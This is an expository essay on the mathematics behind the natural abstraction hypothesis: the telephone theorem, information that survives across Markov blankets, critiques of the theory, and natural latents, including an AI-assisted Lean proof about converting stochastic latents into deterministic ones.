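Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. Each copy has an independent, normally distributed error in length with standard deviation σ. They then cut two copies of each new piece, throw away the pieces they copied, and repeat. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and the lengths in each round form a Markov blanket between the earlier rounds and the later ones.

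No function of the strings that carries information about the original length has exactly the same value in two successive rounds, because every cut adds fresh noise. Yet information about the original length survives forever. The best estimate of it is the average length of the strings in the current round. Round k adds 2ᵏ independent errors, and averaging them gives an error with variance σ²/2ᵏ. The errors from all the rounds add up to

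σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

so the average has a standard error of σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ). This grows with every round but never reaches σ. Even after infinitely many rounds, the strings are as informative as a single noisy copy of the original.

Suppose the original length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and σ is 1 cm. The first round holds about 3.83 bits of information about the length, the second holds about 3.53, and later rounds approach a limit of about 3.33. With only one copy per round, the errors accumulate instead of averaging out, so about 1.73 bits remain after ten rounds, half a bit after a hundred, and less than a hundredth of a bit after ten thousand.

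The constraint carrying the surviving information is that each round's average approximately equals the next round's. The average typically moves by about 0.02σ between rounds 10 and 11, and by less than 0.001σ between rounds 20 and 21. A constraint has to be deterministic only in the limit, which Wentworth calls the "big loophole" in his theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner's version therefore requires the posteriors to converge in probability. Requiring neighbouring posteriors to be exactly equal more and more often would be wrong, because with the strings they never are.

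The slogan therefore needs correcting. Some of the information about the string's length is lost in every round, so it isn't perfectly conserved, but most of it is never lost. The theorem requires only that the losses shrink quickly enough to have a finite total. Wentworth is more accurate on AXRP, where he says that information has to be "arbitrarily perfectly conserved" as it travels.

The quantity that survives is the value the averages settle on, which is the original length plus a fixed error. Three-quarters of that error's variance comes from the first two rounds. People measuring the strings in rounds 50 and 500 would agree almost perfectly, but both would be wrong about the original length by about σ. In this example, f∞ is a function of the distant part of the chain and can't be worked out from the original string alone.

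Wentworth suspected that every constraint that appears only in the limit comes from averaging independent noise like this. As he stated it, the claim is false. In one counterexample, a chain passes along a single bit, and the first link flips it with probability 10%, the second with probability 1%, the third with probability 0.1%, and so on. About half a bit of information survives however long the chain gets. Successive copies agree with a probability that approaches 1 but never reaches it, and nothing is averaged. But this chain is contrived, since each link's error rate has to be a tenth of the previous one's for no reason. Averaging explains how a system could become more reliable with distance while each of its parts stays as noisy as before.

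### When copying is enough

With strings, two copies per round preserve some information however large σ is. Bits are less forgiving. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, describe the known result for a bit that spreads down a tree, with each copy flipping independently with probability δ. The question is whether someone who sees an entire layer, however deep, can guess the original bit better than chance by some fixed margin. They can if

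(1 − 2δ)² × b > 1

and they can't if the left-hand side is below 1. Here b is the tree's branching number, which is simply the number of copies each bit makes if that number is the same everywhere.

At a flip rate of 10%, (1 − 2δ)² is 0.64. A single chain has b = 1 and loses the bit, as the noisy bit in the table did. Copying the bit twice at every step raises b(1 − 2δ)² to 1.28, so some information survives. With two copies per step, information survives forever at a flip rate of 14% but disappears at 15%. Each step weakens every copy's correlation with the source by a factor of 1 − 2δ, and doubling the number of copies only partly makes up for this. When b(1 − 2δ)² is below 1, the random excess of ones or zeros in a layer swamps the excess that comes from the source.

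The threshold also depends on the kind of message. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) replaces bits with labels from an ever larger set. Information then survives when dλ > 1, where d is the average number of copies per step and λ is the probability that a link copies the label instead of replacing it at random. For bits the condition is dλ² > 1, with λ = 1 − 2δ. With two copies per step and λ = 0.6, a label from a huge set survives but a bit doesn't. This makes sense because two distant copies are unlikely to show the same rare label by chance, whereas two random bits match half the time.

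If a tree's layers grow more slowly than exponentially, its branching number is 1, and any noise eventually destroys the bit. Makur and colleagues show that networks whose branches merge can preserve the bit with much smaller layers. In their networks, each variable takes the majority value of several noisy inputs from randomly chosen variables in the previous layer. If the noise is low enough, the layers need to grow only as fast as the logarithm of their depth. With three inputs, a slight majority in one layer is multiplied by about 1.5(1 − 2δ) in the next, so it can persist only if δ is below 1/6.

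The majority vote corrects errors in individual copies, but a layer as a whole never contains more information about the source than the layer before it. Error correction is therefore consistent with the rule that later links can't recover lost information. The same is true when a player in Telephone mishears a word and asks for it again. The previous player still remembers the word, so a blanket drawn between the mishearing and the repeat has to include that player's memory.

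Having many copies of a bit may not be enough to preserve it. In a two-dimensional grid, the layers grow steadily with depth, much faster than the logarithm of the depth. Makur and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that no bit survives in such a grid at any noise level, whatever rule the variables use to combine their inputs, as long as they all use the same one. The grid works like a row of cells that update over time, each taking its inputs only from its neighbours. The random networks preserve the bit because each variable can draw on any part of the previous layer.

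## From the theorem to a claim about concepts, premise by premise

The telephone theorem is about Markov chains, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is about minds. Wentworth connects them with an argument that he mostly makes informally. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Physical influences are local, so many nested blankets lie between any two distant things.
2. Most of the information about a thing disappears on the way through those blankets.
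3. What survives fits into a summary much smaller than the thing itself.
4. Minds mostly predict and affect things at a distance, so they need that summary and can't use anything beyond it.
5. Different minds therefore form the same concepts.

The theorem doesn't establish any of these premises. It assumes the chain of blankets, so the locality has to come from physics. It shows that the amount of information settles down, but the final amount could be anything from none to all of it, so noise and chaos have to account for the loss. The theorem also doesn't cover the size of a summary or anything about minds. It does show that whatever information survives takes the form of quantities on which successive blankets agree in the limit.

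Wentworth valued this description because he wanted to compute the abstractions in real systems and compare them with the concepts people use. Working out directly how one part of a chair depends on another requires listing a probability for every combination of states of many small patches of wood. With ten states per patch and 100 patches, the list has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Finding quantities that agree between two parts only requires solving equations, which is hard but much more feasible.

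In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner advise against treating the theorems as significant evidence for most of the programme's main claims. They think those claims should be judged on intuition, examples and experiments.

### How much survives

A chain in which every link copies the whole message satisfies the theorem, and the surviving quantity is then the message itself, however large. Wentworth nevertheless once described the claim about small summaries as "now basically proven", while noting that the dimension of the summary still needed attention. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the claim is about the summary's low dimension. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. His experience of physics had led him to expect few deterministic constraints in practice, and he now considered this arguably untrue in general.

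Gases fit that expectation. Describing 10²³ molecules takes 6 × 10²³ numbers for their positions and velocities, and only three quantities survive in an ideal box. Solids can preserve far more. A one-terabyte hard drive left in a drawer for a year keeps about eight trillion bits. That summary is tiny compared with the drive's roughly 10²⁵ atoms, but it is still far too large for a mind to use as a concept. Living things also preserve a lot of information. A dividing human cell, for example, passes on billions of letters of DNA.

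The best support for small summaries comes from the record of science. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* cites the many fields in which a few numbers are enough for predictions at a distance, such as the speed of a sled. This is real evidence, but the sample is biased towards problems that people can solve. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gave the example of methanol's freezing point. Nobody tries to explain intuitively why it is −98°C rather than −96°C, because the answer depends on too many interacting details. Textbooks leave such explanations out, so the small summaries they contain partly reflect how much a human reader can follow.

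### A gear seen from another galaxy

The theorem describes what happens in the limit of infinitely many blankets, but people use concepts at ordinary distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with Wentworth's own example of the gear, whose rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away. In another galaxy, noise has wiped out all information about the gear, including its rotation. Wentworth agreed completely and said finite distances had been a major focus of his recent work.

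Suppose a source consists of 100 fragile bits and 10 durable bits. Each link flips each fragile bit with probability 10% and each durable bit with probability one in 100,000. The first link holds about 63 bits of information about the source. The thirtieth holds about 10, nearly all of it about the durable bits, and the thousandth still holds 9.2. After a million links, practically nothing is left. The durable bits, like the gear's rotation, are what an observer at link 500 would want a concept for, but in the theorem's limit no information about them remains.

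Chan, Lang and Jenner have suggested looking for plateaus, where the information stays nearly constant over a long stretch of the chain. But there may not be any. One of Wentworth's readers noted that someone walking away from a picture keeps losing details, and proposed asking how far each piece of information travels instead of whether it reaches infinity. If details fade at every scale, there is no obvious distance at which to identify the concepts.

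Arithmetic guarantees some plateaus when there is little information to lose. If the first link holds 10 bits, the whole chain can lose at most 10. The chain doubles in length 20 times in its first million links, so it loses half a bit or less during at least one of those doublings. This guarantee doesn't help with physical objects, because distance doubles only about 120 times between the width of an atom and the width of the observable universe. If a gear's atoms hold 10²⁴ bits, the gear could lose nearly 10²² of them at every doubling and never reach a plateau. So if everyday objects do have plateaus, the explanation has to come from physics.

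In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth restates the theorem for finite distances. He writes that information must be approximately conserved to travel a nontrivial distance. The same arithmetic supports this, since a one-bit message that still holds half a bit after 1,000 links has lost an average of at most 0.0005 bits per link. But this doesn't help predict which information will get that far.

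### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who had worked on the same problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Wentworth's research in 2023. He liked the goal and many of the intuitions, but thought Wentworth had oversold the mathematics.

Soares explains the hope with a box of gas. Suppose someone has to predict the velocity of molecule number 57 after a long time. A physicist would use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the spread of velocities in a gas at a given temperature. A superintelligence could do no better unless it knew the starting state precisely enough to simulate every collision. Extra precision helps very little because collisions multiply errors. If each collision made an error 100 times larger, measuring the molecules a trillion times more precisely would extend the forecast by only six collisions, and a molecule of air has billions of collisions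 every second. Minds of very different abilities would therefore have to rely on the gas's energy. Soares wanted to know whether windows and trees are natural in a similar sense.

When Soares pressed for details, Wentworth offered a related theorem, which turned out to require infinitely many variables. Soares then constructed a case in which the information in the infinite system was not the limit of the information in larger and larger finite ones. There are only finitely many windows, so he couldn't see how the theorem applied to them. He considered this flaw fatal to the result as it stood, though he thought someone might be able to repair it.

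Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases. He added that they had talked when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak, but he doubted that this fully explained their disagreement.

Soares similarly complained that the telephone theorem has no content except in the infinite case. That is a little too harsh, because the bound on total losses applies to chains of any length. But the bound doesn't identify windows either.

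### One summary for every receiver

Another reader noticed that the theorem seems to run in the wrong direction for a claim about concepts. Its function fₙ(Mₙ) summarises a distant blanket and keeps the information in that blanket about one fixed source. A concept of a gear should summarise the gear and keep the information that helps to predict many different things far away. The reader couldn't see why the theorem would allow anyone to discard information about nearby objects.

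Screening off closes part of this gap without the theorem. Let the summary of the source be P(Mₙ | M₀), a forecast of the nth blanket. Anything outside that blanket depends on the source only through Mₙ, so for any outside variable Y,

P(Y | M₀) = ∑ P(Y | mₙ) P(mₙ | M₀)

where the sum runs over the possible values of the blanket. Anyone who has the forecast can therefore predict Y as well as someone who knows the source completely. One summary does serve every receiver outside the blanket, and the summary for a more distant blanket is always a function of the summary for a nearer one.

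But a summary that serves every receiver may be much larger than the part any one of them needs. If the house in Filan's antenna example had 1,000 antennas instead of two, each broadcasting a different bit, a listener in one beam would need one bit, while a blanket around the whole house would carry 1,000. Two listeners in different beams would have no information in common.

Wentworth imagines one global stock of natural abstractions, from which different agents can draw different concepts. Two agents' concepts might then hardly overlap, so convergence also needs a further claim listed in *Natural Abstractions*, that a general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant. For example, people who have never seen snow lack the concept, but they pick it up from very few examples. This shows that human minds have the flexibility the claim requires, but it is weaker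 evidence about minds that don't share human senses or a human brain.

### Which variables?

Someone has to choose the variables in a Markov chain. Chan, Lang and Jenner show how much can depend on that choice with an example of two particles that are either both on the left or both on the right.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether both particles are about 5 metres to the left or right of a mark. Each particle's position also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. We can tell how the coin landed from either position, so the two positions share almost exactly one bit of information. We can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other. The coin affects only the centre of mass, and the errors in the two new variables are independent, so these variables share no information. Physicists use both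 descriptions. If a natural abstraction is information that shows up in many places, the coin's result is one only in the first description.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. He argued that variables mixing the states of five widely separated patches of space don't make sense, and that an evolving animal's senses wouldn't present the world that way. Redescribing each patch separately is harmless, because it doesn't move information between patches. One of his critics answered that it is reasonable to describe a large group of particles by a centre of mass and a set of distances from it. The critic also warned that many small redescriptions of overlapping patches can add up to one that mixes everything.

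Wentworth has the stronger argument about the centre of mass. In his astronomer's example, a distant star's centre of mass is part of the result of abstraction. It seems a reasonable variable because someone has already discarded the details, so it isn't a fair starting point. But his reply makes the argument depend even more on locality, which now has to supply the variables as well as the blankets.

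In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth argues that energy, particle count and volume summarise a gas for any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent. A critic made a related objection in 2026, responding that physicists can't get from molecules to thermodynamics without making choices. For instance, to define the entropy of a gas, they divide the possible positions and velocities of its molecules into cells, a step known as coarse-graining. The laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells, so different observers could divide them differently and get different large-scale quantities.

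This is a good objection to treating entropy as independent of the observer. It doesn't work as well against energy, particle count and volume, which stay the same because of the laws of motion and the walls of the box, whatever cells anyone draws. But observers do choose how far ahead to predict, and that determines which variables are useful. For about a trillionth of a second, most molecules fly straight and each one's velocity helps to predict where it will be. After a second, the energy is still useful but the individual velocities aren't. After a week in a real kitchen, the initial energy isn't useful either.

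### Information that nobody can use

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, which can be more than any real observer could. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a function that shuffles its possible inputs and is easy to compute. The output determines the input, so no information is lost, but no real observer could feasibly work backwards from the output to find the input.

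The conclusion that minds share concepts is appealing partly because it suggests that people could recognise their own concepts inside an AI system. A system that held the same information in a scrambled form would satisfy the mathematics but still be unreadable. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too, and said in 2023 that he had spent the previous month working mainly on it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists which representations are natural as an open problem.

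Limits on computation also help his argument in one respect. A gas whose molecules followed exact, reversible laws would lose no information about their starting positions, but no realistic mind could work backwards through the collisions to recover them. Under a theory that counted only usable information, the starting positions could therefore count as lost even without quantum noise. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention that a version of information theory with computational limits already exists, but think that adapting the argument to it might take significant work.

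The difference between present and usable information also explains why information can seem to vanish and return. By the data processing inequality, information that reaches a later layer must have survived every layer in between. One reader objected that people have insights, forget them, have them again and then write books. In such cases, something must have carried the information across the gap, such as a notebook or the facts that first prompted the insight. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until others rediscovered them in 1900. Pea plants followed the same ratios throughout, so every blanket between those dates carried the information, even though hardly anyone was using it.

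### What minds do with what reaches them

Even if a definite body of usable information reached every mind, the minds might not form the same concepts from it. A reader of Wentworth's post on the theorem pointed out that every pixel of his visual field counts as information from a distance, yet his model of the world is much smaller. A photograph of a dog contains millions of values that made it from the dog to the camera, but someone who looks at it may remember only a dog on a beach. So the information that survives is an upper limit on what a mind can use, and most of the compression then happens inside the mind, where goals can influence it.

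Wentworth and Lorell offer a reason to expect minds to compress in similar ways. If a mind has to predict some observations from others and can pass only a limited amount of information through some stage of the process, it has an incentive to keep the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between them. They present this as an intuitive expectation, and it seems sensible. But a mind under pressure to save space may also drop connections it doesn't care about, and a shepherd and a vet looking at the same sheep have good reasons to remember different things.

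The theorem also doesn't separate the surviving information into individual concepts. It specifies that information only as a whole, so it gives no mathematical basis for choosing a gear's speed and temperature over mixtures of the two. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that none of the results they reviewed show that abstractions come in discrete units. The topic page *Natural Abstraction* quotes a much stronger claim, that the low-dimensional summaries are "exactly" the concepts humans typically use.

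Soares expects that a definition of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows will include a great many other abstractions too. Which ones a mind pays attention to would then depend on its architecture, training and objectives. The critical post *Abstractions are not Natural* covers similar ground to an earlier post, which argues that natural abstractions depend on the observer. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* suggested that love and humour may be natural for humans but less so for an AI with a different kind of mind. This could be true even if every mind had the same concept of a gear.

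How serious this problem is depends on which minds the hypothesis covers. It usually refers to "most" cognitive systems or a "wide variety" of them, and one reader worried that defenders could dismiss any counterexample as an exception. By 2023 Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which covers brains shaped by evolution and neural networks trained in small steps. Nobody had proved that such systems converge on the same abstractions.

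### The attempt to pin down the form of the summary

Wentworth also hoped to show that abstractions lead to a particularly convenient kind of probability distribution. Even with a small summary of a system in hand, someone still has to describe how the low-level parts behave given that summary, and the description could be extremely complicated. It would be much simpler if the distribution belonged to an exponential family, meaning that it has the form

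p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ) · T(x) − A(θ))

Here T(x) is a short list of features of the data, η(θ) gives each feature a weight, h(x) doesn't depend on the parameters θ, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For tosses of a bent coin, the only feature needed is the number of heads.

The classical Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem connects this form to small summaries. Suppose a summary of fixed size keeps everything that independent measurements from the same distribution reveal about its parameters, however many measurements there are. Under mild conditions, the distribution must then belong to an exponential family. Wentworth's generalised version replaces independent measurements with variables in a sparse network, where each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a small sufficient statistic for the parameters exists, the network has the exponential form apart from a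 limited set of exceptions. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a formal proof, but some technical conditions still need to be clarified.

To apply this to abstraction, Wentworth wanted to replace the parameters with the summary. That requires the summary to be small, which is one of the premises in dispute. It also requires the network to stay sparse once the summary is known, but conditioning on a summary can add connections. For example, 1,000 independent fair coins form a network with no connections. Given the total number of heads, each pair of coins has a correlation of −1/999, so every coin is connected to every other.

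In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth reported that he had found a satisfying proof that natural abstractions have this form, and planned to turn it into a paper. By March 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance the statement was false. The generalised theorem doesn't depend on the failed proof, but its connection to abstraction does. Soares considered the theorem a fairly shallow consequence of an overly strong assumption.

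### The experimental record

Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, he expected in April, September and December 2021 to run experiments soon, but there had been no major tests by March 2023.

*The Plan − 2022 Update* reports two small experiments. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. This "basically did not work". Wentworth also tried to calculate local abstractions, in a sense he didn't specify, in a neural network that generates images, and that went "quite well". He had not written up either experiment, so outsiders couldn't check what had failed or what counted as success.

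He later described two other attempts. In one, he studied a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, but a handful of images that the network got wrong or only just got right dominated the results. In the other, he tried to translate interpretable features between simple generative networks trained on the same data, and this worked much better. An earlier test had come out basically as he predicted, but he called it rough heuristic testing and said the prediction wasn't carefully derived from his theory. When Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the lack of experiments, he replied that he runs experiments to find the right answers for himself, and that convincing other people could wait until he had the whole theory.

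*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes an experiment worth running, though it reports no new one. Researchers would train several kinds of neural network on images or video of the physical world, work out what each one represents internally, and check whether those representations converge. Wentworth regards this side of the problem as much less developed than the mathematics.

Researchers with other aims have also compared networks, with mixed results. *Natural Abstractions* cites work showing that different image-recognition networks often learn similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. It also cites a 2015 study in which Li and colleagues found features that appeared in one network but not in others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations of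 a mathematical task. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Even strong convergence between these networks would be a weak test of the argument from blankets. As the critic of 2026 pointed out, today's networks all learn from photographs, text and code that people produced, at scales that people find interesting. The networks could converge because their training data comes from the same source. Animals are a better test in this respect, and neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle occur in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. But detecting edges is close to the most efficient way to encode an image, so very different visual systems could develop it without sharing a concept of a tree.

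## Redundant information and natural latents: doing without chosen blankets

The telephone theorem gives a different summary for each sequence of blankets. In Filan's example of the house with two antennas, one sequence carries *The Simpsons* and another carries heart rates. Wentworth wanted a single summary that would cover every sequence, and by early 2022 he had a candidate. He had noticed that information can pass through many blankets only if each of them contains it separately, so he stopped choosing blankets and looked directly for information that a system holds in many places. For example, someone can measure almost any patch of a gear's metal to find out how fast the gear is turning, and then use that speed to predict how almost any other patch moves.

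### Discarding values and redrawing them

Wentworth defined redundant information using resampling, a procedure that statisticians use to draw samples from complicated distributions:

1. Start with a sample of all the variables in the system.
2. Pick one variable and discard its value.
3. Draw a new value from that variable's distribution given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat many times, picking different variables.

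The redundant information is whatever can still be learned about the starting values from the final ones after resampling. For example, suppose we discard one person's genome from a large set and draw a replacement based on the others. The others agree with each other at most positions, so the replacement will match them there. At a position where 10% of the others have a mutation, the replacement has it with about 10% probability, whatever the discarded genome had. Resampling therefore preserves what the genomes have in common but loses the individual variation.

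The simplest case has two variables, a coin flip and a written record of it, each redrawn in turn given the other. If the record is always right, each variable determines the other, so the bit survives any number of redraws. But with a record that is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw also has a 10% chance of error, and the bit is gradually lost, as in a chain of noisy copies.

In a large system, information can survive many rounds of resampling and still eventually disappear. Suppose one variable is the length of a stick, and 10,000 others are measurements of it, each with an error of about σ. Each round redraws the length from the measurements and then the measurements from the length, which typically shifts the length by about 0.014σ. These shifts add up as a random walk, moving the length by about 0.1σ in 50 rounds and 10σ in 500,000. With any finite number of measurements, the original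 length is eventually lost. It counts as redundant only if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of rounds does. Wentworth left it to mathematicians to sort out the order of these limits.

Resampling also preserves some information that no single variable contains. For example, suppose X and Y are two fair coin flips and Z records whether they differ. Any two of these variables determine the third, so resampling one given the other two always restores its original value.

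### One summary for every sequence

Let F be a summary of everything that resampling preserves in a system. Wentworth's main claim is that for any endless sequence of nested blankets B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on that share no variables,

I(B₁; Bₙ | F) → 0 as n grows

For the gear, F is its rotation. Once we know the rotation, knowing how one patch of metal rattles doesn't help predict how a distant patch rattles, however we draw the layers between them.

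Resampling a variable requires only the values of its neighbours in the graph, because they screen it off from everything else. Given the starting values, the final values therefore factorise along the same graph as the original system and have the same blankets, so the telephone theorem applies to them. Any information that persists through a long sequence of blankets must consist of quantities that have the same value when computed from each successive blanket.

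But resampling can't change a quantity that can be computed from either of two separate blankets. While it redraws the variables in one blanket, the other blanket keeps the value fixed. So the information that resampling preserves includes these quantities, and no other information passes through the blankets.

Wentworth presented this as a sketch, aiming for the rigour usual in physics, and expected subtle errors. The argument has a gap for quantities that agree only in the limit, such as the average lengths of the copied strings, because each redraw can shift them slightly. It also doesn't apply when blankets overlap, as they do if a graph has a single long arrow from a star to an eye. A graph of local physical interactions avoids this problem. A reader pointed out the more serious limitation that the theorem takes F as given and doesn't show that F is small.

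### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell then developed a definition that works for a finite number of variables. Wentworth and Lorell considered its handling of approximation a major piece that had been missing. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent Λ is natural over two observable parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

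- Mediation: Λ screens off the two parts from each other, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: each part determines Λ by itself, so H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts share, and redundancy means that it contains nothing else. The approximate version allows small errors in both conditions. Both also extend to more than two parts.

In a gas at equilibrium, for example, any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Chaotic collisions scramble nearly everything else, so chunks that aren't too close together are approximately independent once the temperature is known. The temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over the chunks.

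*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) gives the example of a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, and either batch reveals the bias to reasonable precision. The batches have to be large enough for this to work, because a single roll treated as its own batch would reveal little about the bias, even though any 999 rolls together would reveal much more.

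How precisely a coin's bias is specified also matters. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A batch of 1,000 flips then holds about 4.4 bits of information about it, and a second batch of 1,000 adds about half a bit. With longer batches, the second still adds about half a bit. The exact bias is therefore not perfectly redundant, although it is a perfect mediator.

Rounding the bias makes it more redundant but a worse mediator. An extreme version keeps only whether heads or tails came up more often. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. But the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 bits remain once the more common side is known. Using a continuous quantity as an approximate natural latent therefore involves choosing how finely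 to round it.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that any mediator between two parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. Suppose Λ is a mediator and R is redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The parts are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must be too. But both equal R, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ, which means that Λ determines R. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe. If the pipe is the only connection between the two parts, anything present at both ends must have gone through it.

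The theorem tolerates errors, because

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

In the coin example, let R be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Because the exact bias is a perfect mediator between the batches, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R.

A natural latent Λ is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator, which Wentworth and Lorell call a minimal latent. Λ is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable and is the largest of them. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and differ only in how their values are labelled.

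### Translation between two agents

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between a bag of ten red balls and a bag of ten blue ones, with the balls in each bag numbered from 1 to 10. They draw a ball, put it back, and draw again from the same bag. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the two draws. Alice's latent, the variable she uses to explain the connection between the draws, is the colour of the balls. Bob's might be the bag's serial number or the result of the coin toss. When can Alice be sure that Bob's latent determines hers?

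If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that any mediator Bob could use determines it. Wentworth and Lorell show that only a natural latent has this guarantee. Bob could use the first ball as his latent, since it trivially screens itself off from the second, or he could use the second ball. If Bob's latent always determines Alice's, each ball must therefore determine it too, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice's latent also included the name of the person drawing the balls, it would still be a mediator, but Bob's latent might contain no information about the name.

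The guarantee requires both agents to agree on how to divide the observations into parts, and Bob's latent to explain the whole connection between those parts. It is also weaker than the word "translation" suggests. Bob's latent could be a complete recording of one part of the world, which would determine Alice's concept even if Bob had no such concept. Working out Alice's concept from his latent might also take far too much computation. The two agents have equivalent latents only if both use natural ones.

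Wentworth and Lorell expect this to be common, partly because a mind whose reasoning shouldn't depend on any single input has a reason to track the largest redundant variable. That is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Exact natural latents and the telephone limit

Colour is an exact natural latent over the two draws because the balls always have the same colour and, given that colour, their numbers are independent. Every exact natural latent between two variables has this form. Redundancy requires a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, and mediation requires the two variables to be independent given the shared value. Conversely, if two variables satisfy such a constraint and are independent given the shared value, that value is a natural latent.

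Both conditions can easily fail. If the person doesn't put the first ball back, the second ball can't have the same number, so the balls share 0.15 bits of information even when the colour is known. If someone paints one of the red balls blue, the two draws no longer always match in colour, and the exact constraint disappears. An exception with a probability of one in a million would have the same effect, which is why the approximate version matters in practice.

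The telephone theorem also gives a deterministic constraint when a link loses no information about the source. In the earlier chain with one exact bit and one noisy bit, the exact bit is an approximate natural latent between the source and the tenth link, with a mediation error of about 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same in any Markov chain where one component of the state almost never changes and the rest mixes thoroughly.

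But the telephone theorem applies to every Markov chain, and many chains have no exact natural latent. For example, the copied strings keep some information about the original string's length forever, but no exact constraint connects the original to the copy in the fiftieth round.

The telephone theorem also covers only information about the source. Two neighbouring players may share other information, such as a cough that one copied from the other, and a natural latent over their messages would have to include it. Natural latents, however, don't require an infinite chain. A gear's rotation can be a natural latent over two patches of its metal, even though no information about it reaches another galaxy.

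### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell have also used a looser redundancy condition. A *stochastic* natural latent must still be a mediator, but the parts don't have to determine it. Instead, someone who knows either part must learn nothing more about the latent from the other. Latents that satisfy the original condition are called *deterministic*.

A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrated the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a mirror that may fog and skin that may get goosebumps, depending on the temperature. If both change at the same threshold, seeing either one shows which side of the threshold the temperature is on, and the other adds nothing. Neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic one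 is whether the temperature is above or below the threshold.

When the conditions hold exactly, a stochastic latent always contains a deterministic one plus some noise, and the noise is easy to remove. It matters whether this also works when the conditions hold only approximately, because stochastic latents are easier to find in data, while deterministic latents give the cleaner guarantee of translation. To find a stochastic latent, researchers can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked for a proof of the approximate case in *$500 bounty problem*, and four months later they announced their own.

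Their proof first replaced the latent with a new one, drawn at random using only X₁. The other part then adds nothing to what X₁ reveals about the new latent, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The proof relied on an earlier result that this replacement doesn't increase the other errors much. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the step was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. The translation theorem was unaffected because it uses deterministic latents from the start. But Wentworth and Lorell had believed they could consider only these latents without losing generality, and they no longer had a proof.

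*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) examined some simple candidates for the deterministic latent. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, but it explains none of the information that the parts share. A copy of X₁ is a perfect mediator, but X₂ may not determine it. These candidates are always available, so a useful theorem has to guarantee a better latent than these.

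In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that he had produced with AI models and checked in Lean. It covers any two variables with finitely many possible values. There is always a deterministic latent D such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|D) + H(D|X₁) + H(D|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)]

where C is the same for all distributions. The left side is the total deterministic error of D, and the bracket on the right is the total stochastic error of Λ. Another researcher had independently formalised the conjecture by hand, and the proof covered that version too. This is useful protection against an AI system proving a slightly different statement from the intended one.

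The proof gave C = 1771, far above the 9 that Wentworth and Lorell had claimed in 2025. A contributor using the AI model Fable lowered it to 698, and further work brought it down to 96. Lorell had estimated from numerical tests that the true value was about 1.84, but another contributor found that C must be at least 1.948. A separate Lean proof covers more than two variables, with a constant that depends on the number of variables.

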